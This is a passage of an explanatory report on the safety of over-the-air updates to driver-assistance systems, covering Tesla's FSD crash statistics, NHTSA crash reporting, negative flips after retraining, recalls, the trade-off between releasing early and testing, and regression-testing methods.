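Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. If half of all tow-away crashes set one off (an assumed figure), an average car would appear twice as safe as average. Another objection in the letter is that Tesla compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and often lacks modern safety features.

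Both objections to Tesla's public claims are sound, but they do not apply to the main comparison in its European evidence, which defines a collision the same way for FSD and manually driven Teslas. However, the comparison with Teslas that lack active safety features has the same problem with age.

The other two objections also apply to the European evidence. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it. If FSD steers badly and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla records a manual collision. If 20 of the manual highway collisions in 2025 were of this kind, counting them as FSD collisions would raise the rate ratio from 0.55 to about 0.64. A longer window would wrongly attribute some unrelated crashes to FSD.

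The last objection is that Tesla relies on cars to report their own crashes. A car whose communications fail in a severe crash may send nothing, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the data. Missing reports could affect manual driving as much as FSD, in which case the ratio would change little. But Tesla has told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify crashes with FSD engaged, which is a problem on the FSD side of the comparison.

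RDW rejected the claim that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW says that it compared test cars using FSD in Europe with the most recent Teslas without it, and that its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs, spending over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads.

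That is a good answer to the complaint about old American cars, since RDW did not use them as its baseline. It is less convincing on collisions because the European data covered only 1.8 million kilometres, over which ordinary Tesla drivers would have had about one major or minor collision. RDW's conclusion is therefore probably based more on its test runs and on frequent events such as hard braking, but it has not published the analysis. Tesla says that RDW also took part in a months-long audit of the North American collision records. An audit can find collisions that Tesla put in the wrong group, but not crashes that never reached its records.

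### What the Standing General Order collects

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 or automated driving system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before. As of June 2026, the latest version of the order did not require manufacturers to report how many cars they had on the road or how far those cars had driven.

The reports give counts of crashes, not rates. Suppose one manufacturer reports 60 crashes and another reports 10, but the first company's cars drove 3 billion miles with the system on and the second's drove 100 million. The first then had 2 crashes per 100 million miles and the second had 10. A reader who saw only the counts would wrongly think the first had the higher crash rate. NHTSA warns that the data are not "normalized or adjusted by any measure of exposure".

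The counts also depend on how a manufacturer finds out about crashes. A company whose cars send data automatically will probably learn about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The order does not cover near misses, such as when a driver has to brake to stop the car from hitting a child.

NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects. A count of crashes can serve that purpose, because a cluster of crashes into stopped vehicles is worth investigating whatever the mileage. The senators want the order to do more, and asked NHTSA to require mileage, the number of vehicles, the type of road and the operating conditions, along with reports of some incidents that are not crashes. Their list of new requirements does not include software version. They also complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes.

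### What data by software version would add

None of these sources publishes both collisions and miles for each software version. PARTS groups cars by model year and by the equipment they had when new, so an update that changed the emergency brake years later would not show up in its data. RDW now has Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, but its published figures do not separate versions. Tesla divides its figures by year and quarter, and each period may include several versions.

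In Tesla's quarterly figures, the major-collision rate with FSD on local roads in North America was 0.53 per million miles in the third quarter of 2025. In October, the only month of the fourth quarter in the data, it was 1.16, slightly above the manual rate of 1.03.

The October figure comes from 15 collisions. If the underlying rate had been constant all year, a month with that many would occur less than 1% of the time. But the data cover four types of road and several quarters, so at least one odd figure is fairly likely to appear by chance. The rate on urban collectors fell in the same month.

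Tesla's European test cars moved from version 13 to version 14 around that time. If customers' cars did too, the rise might reflect a fault in the new version, or drivers trying it in more difficult places. It might equally be chance. A table of miles and collisions for each version in October would help distinguish these explanations, and Tesla presumably has the records to produce one.

Tesla's fleet is large enough for such a table to be useful. With FSD on, its cars had about one major collision per 5 million miles in 2025, the rate assumed in the earlier update example. Engineers would need the same 820 million miles to detect a 20% rise reliably, which would take three months at October's pace. Counting minor collisions as well gives four times as many events and cuts the time to about three weeks. This assumes that the whole fleet runs one version and that minor and major collisions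 rise together.

Version numbers alone would not remove the confounders, because people who install an update early may drive differently from those who wait. A manufacturer could deal with this by sending the new version to a randomly chosen half of its cars for a month, so that weather, traffic and drivers would be alike, on average, in both halves. The analysts should count every collision in each half, including those in manual driving, because the collision rate per FSD mile could mislead. If the new version led people to use FSD on harder roads, as version 13 seems to have done, that rate could rise even if the drivers were safer overall.

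## Can an improvement make the system less safe?

Comparing the crash rates of two software versions shows only which is safer across the whole fleet. The version with the lower overall rate can still be worse in the dark, or worse for cyclists, if its improvements elsewhere are larger. For example, after retraining, the toy detector described earlier began to detect a pedestrian at night but stopped detecting a cyclist by day.

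### A better average and a broken promise

Suppose engineers test an old and a new detector on the same 100,000 pedestrians. The old version misses 2,000 and the new one misses 1,500, so the miss rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. To find out which pedestrians went from detected to missed or from missed to detected, the engineers have to compare the results one pedestrian at a time.

| | New version detects | New version misses |
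|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 97,300 | 700 |
| Old version misses | 1,200 | 800 |

The new version fixes 1,200 of the old misses and breaks 700 detections that used to work. Each of the 700 is a negative flip, a sample that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The rate is

negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all samples = 700 ÷ 100,000 = 0.7%

The two totals are not enough to work out how many pedestrians the old version detected but the new one misses. If the new version misses 1,500 pedestrians, the old version might have detected anywhere from none to all of them.

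The engineers then split the results by time of day.

| | Pedestrians | Old misses | Fixed | Broken | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80,000 | 1,200 (1.5%) | 1,000 | 100 | 300 (0.4%) |
| Night | 20,000 | 800 (4%) | 200 | 600 | 1,200 (6%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,200 | 700 | 1,500 (1.5%) |

The new version of the detector is better overall, but it misses 50% more pedestrians at night than the old one. If the safety case claimed a miss rate of no more than 5% at night, only the old version meets that claim.

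Engineers have to compare fixes with breaks within each driving condition, and they need enough test images of that condition for the comparison. Even if most of the 700 breaks are at night, the system would have improved slightly at night if 700 of the 1,200 fixes were there too.

The negative flip rate also weights every flip equally, whether the detector misses a distant pedestrian in a single image or a nearby one for a full second.

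### How common are negative flips?

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate and measured it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, twice on the same photographs. The two versions had almost the same error rate, but the first was right and the second wrong on 6.44% of the test photographs. The table shows this result and three others as percentages of the test photographs.

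| Change | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 6.39 |
| Larger network (ResNet-50) | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 9.28 |
| Different, larger network (DenseNet-161) | 30.24 | 22.86 | 4.03 | 11.41 |
| Twice as many training images | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 8.91 |

The last column can be calculated from the others, because the fall in the error rate equals the positive flips minus the negative ones. The update in the bottom row is the closest to what a car manufacturer does when it collects more data and retrains. It cut errors by about a sixth, but for every nine photographs it corrected, it misclassified four that the old model had got right.

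Ordinary training minimises the average error. Many different sets of weights have nearly the same average error but make their mistakes on different images, and nothing in the training keeps the mistakes on the same images. Starting from the old model's weights instead of from scratch did not prevent negative flips either. Yan and colleagues also found that the networks tended to be uncertain about the images that flipped, but they were uncertain about many other images too, so uncertainty did not clearly predict which images would flip.

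These networks got about a quarter to a third of the photographs wrong, which would be hopeless in a car. To compare models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divided the negative flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models made their mistakes independently:

relative rate = negative flip rate ÷ ((1 − old error) × new error)

Training ResNet-18 again gave a relative rate of about 30%. If the same rate applied to the assumed pedestrian detector, the update would break about 450 detections rather than 700. We don't know whether it applies to pedestrians on a road, because classifying photographs is a different task from finding people in them.

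Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) still found the effect in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, which studied updates that add categories. In one ImageNet comparison, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, yet 6.14% of the test images from those categories were negative flips. They attribute this to new categories competing with the old ones. A network picks the category with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between the right category's score and the next highest. If engineers taught a detector to recognise e-scooter riders, for example, the margin for cyclists could shrink, and a slight shift in scores would then be enough to misclassify a cyclist. Training methods can reduce negative flips, but neither team's eliminated them.

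An update can also weaken a model in ways that an ordinary test set doesn't measure. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) examines adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Newer models resisted more of these alterations overall, but an attacker could fool them on some images where the older model had resisted. The newer models usually still classified the unaltered versions correctly, so engineers who tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

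### When the detector improves and the driving does not

In a modular system, a more accurate detector can make driving less safe if the planner was tuned to the old detector's errors. Suppose the old detector reports distances 10% too short, and engineers have tuned the planner to start braking when the reported distance to an obstacle is 30 metres, which is a true distance of 33.3 metres. At 60 km/h, braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 27.8 metres to stop, so it stops 5.6 metres from the obstacle. With an accurate detector and the same planner, the car starts braking at a true distance of 30 metres and stops only 2.2 metres from the obstacle.

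The manufacturer then installs a detector that reports distances correctly. The planner still waits for a reading of 30 metres, which is now the true distance, so the car stops only 2.2 metres short of the obstacle. On a slightly slippery road, where it can brake at only 4.5 metres per second squared, the car would stop in time with the old detector but hit the obstacle with the new one. The planner's engineers had relied, perhaps without knowing it, on the old detector's error. Every test of the detector alone would still have shown an improvement.

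*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measured how often better detection led to worse braking decisions on recorded driving scenes. Across ten pairs of detectors, replacing one with the other made the braking decision worse in 37–52% of the frames where the decision changed. Better detection helped mainly because the good changes were larger than the bad ones.

Most of these harms affect the car's progress along its route rather than whether it crashes. In one experiment, a detector that worked on larger images changed a conventional planner's score in 1,004 of 12,146 scenes, and the score got worse in 62% of those. Nearly all of the 1,004 scenes involved a change in how far the car got along its route. Only 110 involved a change in whether the car caused a collision, with about 47 changes for the worse and 63 for the better. The interval around the share that got worse runs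 from 30% to 55%, which includes an even split, so the larger images may not have reduced collisions.

In the same test on an end-to-end model, sharper camera images changed the score in 7,596 scenes, more than seven times as many. The score got worse in 42% of those. The comparison is rough because the two changes were not identical, but it fits the earlier point that a change to one stage of an end-to-end model can affect everything after it.

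Ordinary detection scores are a poor guide to these effects. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) instead scored detectors by how much their output changed the planner's decisions. When people judged pairs of detection results from the same scene, they agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard ones.

### Moved thresholds and missing sensors

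Retraining can shift the balance between missed and false detections even if the detector's score threshold stays the same. If the new version scores every object 0.1 lower than before, keeping the old threshold has the same effect as raising it by 0.1, and the detector will miss more objects.

A Hyundai recall shows how hard it is to judge such a trade. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai filed with NHTSA, the company recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their emergency braking could act earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai attributed this to camera software that it had "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending crash. It had received 376 reports in 18 months, including four of crashes in which another car hit the Hyundai from behind. The problem came from the original tuning, not from an update, and the remedy is an update that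 changes when the brakes act.

If the new tuning makes the car brake later, it will also brake later when the danger is real. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. If braking at 7 metres per second squared would only just have stopped it in time without the delay, it will now hit the obstacle at about 22 km/h.

The loss could be as large as the gain. Suppose one in 1,000 of these vehicles would have a serious rear-end crash each year without emergency braking, or about 420 in total. Each percentage point of effectiveness lost with the new tuning would then add about four crashes a year, a higher rate than the four in 18 months that prompted the recall. Hyundai tested the new tuning on tracks in California and South Korea but did not estimate this effect in its report to NHTSA.

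Removing radar involves a similar trade-off: it reduces false detections but makes the system less likely to detect a vehicle in fog. Tesla's change to cameras alone also affected older cars. The vehicles in the poor-visibility investigation go back to model year 2016, and NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, so software can stop using a radar that is still in a customer's car.

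### Recalls that followed updates

The clearest case of an update causing a fault began late on Saturday 23 October 2021, when Tesla sent a new release to customers testing the beta version of FSD. Tesla's chronology, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), covers the next three days:

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday morning | Customers began to report false collision warnings and false emergency braking |
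| Within hours | Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not installed it, and switched off the two functions or restored older software on the others |
| Sunday evening | Engineers reproduced the fault, found the cause and wrote a correction |
| Monday morning | Tesla began sending out the correction, after testing it overnight |
| Tuesday | Tesla decided to treat the matter as a recall |

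The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes.

The cause was a break in communication between two computer chips when the car woke from a mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently, and the software could calculate a negative velocity for other vehicles, as if they were moving backwards. Engineers might have missed the fault if they ran the same networks on stored images, because it appeared only on a car that had just woken up.

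Tesla responded fast, and only a limited group had received the release. But the quickest way to stop the false braking was to switch off emergency braking, so some owners briefly lost a protection they had before the update.

In Rivian's September 2025 recall, by contrast, an update removed an old fault. On 14 May 2025, a Rivian R1S using the company's hands-free Level 2 system hit the car in front at 6 mph in stop-and-go traffic, injuring nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), Rivian blames a misclassification by the software and a driver who did not brake. NHTSA (2025) warns that the software may fail to identify a vehicle ahead. The car was running version 2025.14, but Rivian recalled all 24,214 vehicles built with any version before 2025.18.30, going back to April 2024.

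Rivian released the corrected software on 3 June, 20 days after the crash, but did not decide on a recall until 29 August, when most cars probably already had the fix. More than 99% had it when Rivian filed its report. By July 2026, 24,150 cars had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026). This case is fair evidence for fast updates, but the correction changed how the software classifies objects, so it could have caused negative flips of its own. Rivian's report does not mention a check for them.

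Two recalls in 2026 concern repairs that went wrong under earlier recalls. Audi's software update removed the on-screen button and icon for the lane-departure warning from 1,620 cars from 2019, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V125* (2026). Ford recalled 1,013 Lincoln Nautilus cars from 2019 because an incorrect repair had left an old fault in place, so lane centring might still not detect when drivers took their hands off the wheel for a long time, as CarPro (2026) reports.

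Failed repairs are not unusual. AutoSoftToday's *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary* (2026) counts 15 software recalls in the United States that month, three of which followed up on incomplete remedies. The count covers all vehicle software, including software for airbags and instrument panels.

An update can also add a hazard through behavior that the engineers intended. Some versions of Tesla's FSD beta let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if certain conditions held. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists the conditions, which include good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Because the conditions depended on what the car detected, a pedestrian it missed would not have stopped it from rolling through.

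No manufacturer in these recalls traced a new fault to retraining. The evidence that retraining causes faults comes from laboratory tests, and the recalls show only that updates can cause them in other ways. But the recalls are weak evidence that retraining is safe, because complaints may not reveal the faults it causes. False braking when a car wakes from a parked mode produces dozens of similar complaints in a day, while 700 newly missed pedestrians, scattered over different roads and nights, might never produce two similar complaints.

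### The cost of waiting

Testing for such faults takes time, and people crash in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known argument against waiting. It compares allowing highly automated vehicles onto the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios behind the report:

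| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves 520,000 more lives. This is partly because, under the model's assumptions, cars improve faster when they drive more. In these scenarios, however, that brings near-perfect cars forward by only five years. People also take decades to replace their cars, so a later start delays the benefit for a long time.

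When Kalra and Groves varied their assumptions, the permissive policy still saved more lives over the shorter term "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over the longer term, it saved more lives in every combination of assumptions they explored.

But the assumptions do much of the work. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that the user supplies the cars' initial safety, how it changes over time, how fast people adopt the cars and how easily manufacturers can upgrade them. The model then calculates the deaths. It cannot say whether cars really will improve, or whether a regulator could tell that a car is 10% safer, which RAND calls a critical unknown. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the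 industry, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

The report is about when to introduce driverless technology, so its totals don't apply to an update for a Level 2 system. An over-the-air update can reach most of a fleet in days or weeks, whether the manufacturer releases it now or in three months. Waiting therefore loses three months of benefit, without further losses from decades of slow adoption. The principle still applies, and a manufacturer can work out how much benefit would be lost by delaying a particular update.

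### Release now or test for three months?

Suppose a fleet has 25 serious crashes a month and a new version would prevent 10% of them. Holding it back for three months costs

25 × 0.10 × 3 = 7.5 crashes

Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the update is a bad one, which raises the crash rate by 50%, and that nobody notices for five months. The expected cost of releasing it at once is

25 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 5 ≈ 3.1 crashes

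On these assumed figures, the manufacturer should release the update. If the update would prevent only 2% of crashes, waiting would lead to an expected 1.5 extra crashes, fewer than releasing it now. The two options are equal at an improvement of about 4.2%, whatever the size of the fleet, because both expected totals are proportional to the number of crashes a month, here 25.

The comparison assumes that three months of testing would find the fault. If the tests would find only 40% of such faults, waiting prevents about 1.3 expected crashes but allows 1.5 that the update would have prevented, so it is safer to release even the 2% improvement at once. Delay improves safety only if the time is used to find faults. A manufacturer that spends the three months repeating tests the update has already passed prevents few crashes while drivers go without the improvement.

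The chance of a bad update matters just as much, and nobody has good data on it. For the 10% improvement, the manufacturer should wait if that chance is above 12%. The five-month figure may be too pessimistic. By the earlier calculation, engineers could expect to detect a 50% rise in crashes after about five weeks, the time this fleet normally takes to have 30 crashes. If they withdrew the update then, the risk of a bad update would add less than one expected crash. They would need longer if crash reports arrived late or the cause was hard to trace.

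A large improvement to a dangerous system therefore justifies a quick release, but a small improvement rarely justifies skipping a test that would probably find a serious fault. The manufacturer often does not know which kind of update it has, because the 10% figure is an estimate from tests that may have missed the night-time pedestrians.

### What expected harm leaves out

The figure of 3.1 crashes is an average. The update has a 95% chance of causing no extra crashes and a 5% chance of causing about 62. At those odds, a manufacturer that releases an update every month has a 46% chance of releasing at least one bad update in a year.

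Every car that installs a bad update has the same fault, whereas one driver's misreading of a road sign does not make other drivers misread it. The first foggy day after an update could expose thousands of cars to the same failure before anyone has collected the reports. Switching off the faulty function, as Tesla did for its beta testers, would remove its protection from the whole fleet at once. However, a manufacturer can correct a million cars far faster than anyone could retrain a million drivers. Expected harm accounts for the crashes but not for how they cluster, and a cluster would be most likely to set off the backlash that Kalra feared.

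An update that lowers the total number of misses can also put some people at greater risk. In the pedestrian example, the new detector misses 900 fewer people by day but 400 more at night. Someone who walks home from a night shift is less safe than before, and a driver who has learned to expect the car to brake for pedestrians after dark is relying on a detector that now misses more of them. If the safety case limits the miss rate at night to 5%, better daytime results do not help meet that limit.

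The opposite rule, that no update may make anything worse, would also be harmful. Yan and colleagues found negative flips in every pair of models they compared, so a manufacturer that accepted none would never replace a network, and faults like Rivian's would stay in customers' cars. A limit on a hazard is easier to meet than a guarantee about every image, because the new detector can miss some pedestrians at night that the old one found and still meet the 5% limit, provided that it finds enough others that the old one missed in the same conditions.

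## What must be tested again after an update?

Engineers rarely repeat every test after an update. The standards require them to work out what the change could affect and repeat the affected work. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, requires an impact analysis to determine "which software modules are impacted" and which earlier safety activities the engineers must repeat, according to *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016). Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, someone submits a change request, engineers analyse it, the organisation decides whether to go ahead, and the team makes and documents the change.

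The amount of re-testing depends on the size of the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots in general, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system for changes to its core behaviour. It adds that a better average benchmark score is not enough to justify a release. Matching the tests to the size of the change is difficult when a manufacturer retrains a detector, because the manufacturer has to test the detector to find out how much its behaviour has changed.

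### Why the effects of retraining are hard to confine

As the toy detector showed, retraining can change results far from the cases that engineers meant to improve, and engineers can't tell which results changed by reading the new weights. Kokaly (2017) reports that even with ordinary software, engineers find it harder to trace a change to requirements and test cases than to other code.

Regression testing means rerunning tests to check that a change has not broken something that worked. Testers normally assume that a change affects only the parts of the system close to it. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025) argue in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* that this assumption fails in autonomous systems, where a small change can cascade through perception, planning and control. The *Safety Management Workflows* of Eclipse S-CORE, an open automotive software platform,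 have engineers analyse each change at the module or component level. This suits modules with well-defined interfaces, but it could miss a planner that depends on a detector's errors. The planner described earlier, for example, braked in time only because the old detector reported distances 10% too short.

The effects can be much larger in an end-to-end model. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied one in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. Its perception part passes a list of numbers, instead of labelled boxes, to the part that decides how to drive. In a simulator, the car had to turn right at a junction without traffic lights and merge into dense traffic. Its driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane. The original model scored 98.58 out of 100.

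The researchers then replaced the perception part and kept the driving part. In the mildest case, the new perception part had the same design, sensors and training data as the old one and differed only in the random starting point of its training. It mapped the road almost exactly as well, but the driving score fell to 34.91. Each perception part had learned its own arrangement of numbers, and the driving part could use only the old one.

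### Making the change smaller

Li and colleagues fixed the mismatch with a small conversion layer, which they call a stitcher. They trained it to convert the new perception part's numbers into the arrangement the driving part uses, and changed nothing else. The table gives the driving scores for their better type of stitcher.

| What changed in the perception part | No repair | Driving part retrained | Stitcher |
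|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point only | 34.91 | 99.12 | 98.51 |
| Number and position of cameras | 15.31 | 97.56 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real images, then used in the simulator | 34.76 | 35.10 | 89.88 |

In the last row, the stitcher kept 91% of the original score, while retraining the driving part hardly helped. With the new cameras, training the stitcher took 0.91 hours and retraining the driving part took 22.18 hours.

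Those hours cover adapting the model but don't include testing it. The driving part keeps the same weights but receives different inputs, so its old test results no longer apply. In a single kind of manoeuvre, the repaired model with the new cameras scored about seven points less than the original. A manufacturer would have to find out whether the lost points came from slow progress or from collisions.

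Engineers can also train the new network to keep more of the old network's correct answers. In distillation, they train the new network to imitate another network's outputs as well as to match the labels. Yan and colleagues, who defined the negative flip rate, gave extra weight to imitating the old network on images it had classified correctly. The ELODI method trains one network to imitate the average output of several networks, because averaging removes some of the chance differences between training runs.

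Ricci and colleagues designed their method for updates that add categories. During training, they add a bonus, k, to the network's scores for the new categories:

loss = −log( e^(z_y + Δ_y) ÷ Σ e^(z_i + Δ_i) )

Here z_i is the score for category i, y is the right category, and Δ equals k for new categories and 0 for old ones. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cyclist a score of 3 for "cyclist", an old category, and 2 for "e-scooter rider", a new one. Setting k = 1 raises the second score to 3, so the two tie and training continues to push the "cyclist" score up. When training ends, the engineers remove the bonus, and "cyclist" keeps the extra margin. This method makes the network worse at the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues also train it to imitate both the old network and a new one that they train in the ordinary way on all the categories.

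The table compares the methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Negative flips, ImageNet | Overall error, ImageNet | Negative flips, CIFAR-100 | Overall error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.15 | 32.88 | 14.04 | 39.12 |
| Imitating the old network | 8.09 | 32.69 | 11.94 | 38.79 |
| ELODI | 7.61 | 32.13 | 10.56 | 38.45 |
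| Ricci and colleagues | 6.09 | 32.76 | 9.26 | 38.55 |

The method reduces negative flips by about a third without increasing the overall error. A variant reduces them slightly more on ImageNet, to 6.02%, but raises the overall error to 34.12%. The main drawback is that engineers have to train two networks for every release. The finished network needs no extra computing power in the car.

A carmaker might gain less, because if engineers only add more night images, there are no new categories, so the bonus has no effect and only the imitation remains. These results also come from classifying photographs, and an update that made a car newly miss 6% of pedestrians would be alarming. Better training reduces the number of regressions, but tests are still needed to find those that remain.

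### A regression set with a limit for each group

Testing a new version can start with a regression set, a fixed collection of cases used to test every version. Engineers divide the set into groups that matter for safety, such as pedestrians at night, cyclists, wheelchair users and road workers. Before they see any results, they choose a limit, δ, for each group on how much worse the new version may be.

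Engineers can compare the new version with the old one using a non-inferiority test, as medical researchers do with treatments. They assume that the new version is worse by at least a margin δ and accept it only if the data rule that out. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because, with a small group, it will often find "no significant difference" even if the new version is much worse.

If the new version breaks b detections and fixes c among n people, the change in the miss rate is

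d = (b − c) ÷ n

and the highest change that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

d + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The group passes if this figure is below δ. The table applies a limit of one percentage point to the detector from the earlier example, which missed fewer pedestrians overall but more at night. The figures for wheelchair users are also assumed.

| Group | People | Broken | Fixed | Change in miss rate (points) | Highest plausible change (points) | Result |
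|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians by day | 80,000 | 100 | 1,000 | −1.13 | −1.06 | Pass |
| Pedestrians at night | 20,000 | 600 | 200 | +2.00 | +2.23 | Fail |
| Wheelchair users | 400 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +1.64 | Fail |
| Wheelchair users, larger set | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | +0.74 | Pass |

The update fails because of the night results, although it would pass easily if engineers tested all pedestrians together. It also fails for the 400 wheelchair users. The new version missed no more of them than the old one did, but 400 people are too few to rule out a real increase of one percentage point in the miss rate.

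The number of people needed depends on how many results flip in either direction. For an update that truly changes nothing on average, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of people whose result flips) ÷ δ²

With 4% of results flipping and a limit of one percentage point, the test needs about 2,500 different wheelchair users. A training method that halved the flips would also halve the number of users needed.

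Dividing the set into many groups makes it harder for a harmless update to pass. An update with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 groups would pass in all of them about 1% of the time. Raising its chance of passing in all 20 to 80% would take roughly 6,200 people in every group. Engineers under pressure may prefer to retrain and try again, but that weakens the test. A version that is worse by exactly the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if five such versions take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

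Small regressions can add up over several releases, so engineers also need a fixed point of comparison, such as the version in the original safety case or that case's absolute limit of 5% at night.

A regression set catches changes only in the cases it contains. Developers who use it for years also learn what is in it and may tune the network to suit it, so some cases should stay hidden from them.

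Changes to the test software can also mislead engineers. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested networks that judge which of two videos is physically possible, and found that their scoring code had been averaging in padding zeros. Correcting this raised one network's accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the results of 11 of the 506 tests. Another change to the scoring raised accuracy to 51.1%, even though the number of tests the network got right fell from 228 to 226. The percentage rose because fewer tests gave a clear result, and the calculation left out the unclear ones. The network's weights were the same throughout. A carmaker that improves its test software between releases therefore has to retest the old detector with the new software before comparing the two versions of the detector.

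### Choosing which simulated drives to run

Simulated drives take far longer than tests on single images, so engineers may run only some of the drives. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CRISP for choosing which ones. Three of the researchers work at General Motors, but the team tested software from a public example by MathWorks, which makes engineering software.

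The tests cover adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on seven simulated vehicles in 22 driving scenarios. The car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and within a metre of the centre of its lane. The full set has 224 tests and takes 59 hours to run.

CRISP ranks the tests by how close the old software came to failing them and runs the closest first. If a test required the car to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and it never came closer than 25 metres, its margin was five metres. To skip some tests, CRISP compares the seven vehicles' margins in each scenario. If they differ by less than a threshold, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin, on the assumption that the other six would get the same result. On a stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, for example, it tested only a pickup truck.

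The researchers made five updates that impaired the software, such as one that limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force. At the highest threshold, CRISP saved an average of 3.3 hours per update and identified 78.8% of the failing tests, but results varied widely between updates. For one cruise-control update, it identified 95.6% of the failing tests and saved about four hours. For a lane-keeping update that shortened how far ahead the controller planned, it missed 17 of the 25 failing tests. At a low threshold, it missed no failing tests for either cruise-control update.

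The eight failures that the selection caught are enough to stop the release, but if engineers fix only those and run the same selection again, they could miss the other 17 again. CRISP also saved less than a third of the time needed to run all the relevant tests, which was about 15 hours for cruise control and 9.5 for lane keeping. A company could save as much time without skipping any tests by running its simulations on several computers at once.

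All five updates changed conventional controllers, not neural networks. CRISP predicts where the new software will fail from how narrowly the old software passed each test. This worked badly for the update that changed the cruise control's following distance, where CRISP needed nine tests to find the first failure and a random order needed about three. Old margins could predict failures even less well after a detector is retrained, since Yan and colleagues found that a network's uncertainty did not clearly predict which images would flip from right to wrong.

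### Replaying past failures

Manufacturers can also keep a library of failures they have already fixed and replay them on every new version. A recording is enough to test a detector, but testing a planner requires a simulated scene in which other vehicles react. A library for BlueCruise could include the San Antonio crash, in which the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped car.

If engineers trained the new version on that scene, passing it again proves little. They also need to test variations, such as another vehicle, a wet road or a later lane change, and each variation has to keep whatever caused the original failure. A variation based only on the type of failure can easily lose that cause, because two collisions can have different causes. In one case from *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car crashed into another road user whose path crossed its own.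 A language model that received only the type of failure wrote a variation in which the car ran a red light instead.

The method first describes the cause of the failure, then has a language model propose changes to the weather, the route or the other road users. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a runnable scene, and people review the outcome. The resulting variations kept the original cause 6.7 percentage points more often than variations from a language model working without these steps, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.104). If borderline cases are included, the difference is 10.6 points and statistically significant.

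Replay works well for detecting an old fault that has come back, but it is much less likely to reveal a new one, such as the toy detector's missed cyclist.

### Running the new model silently

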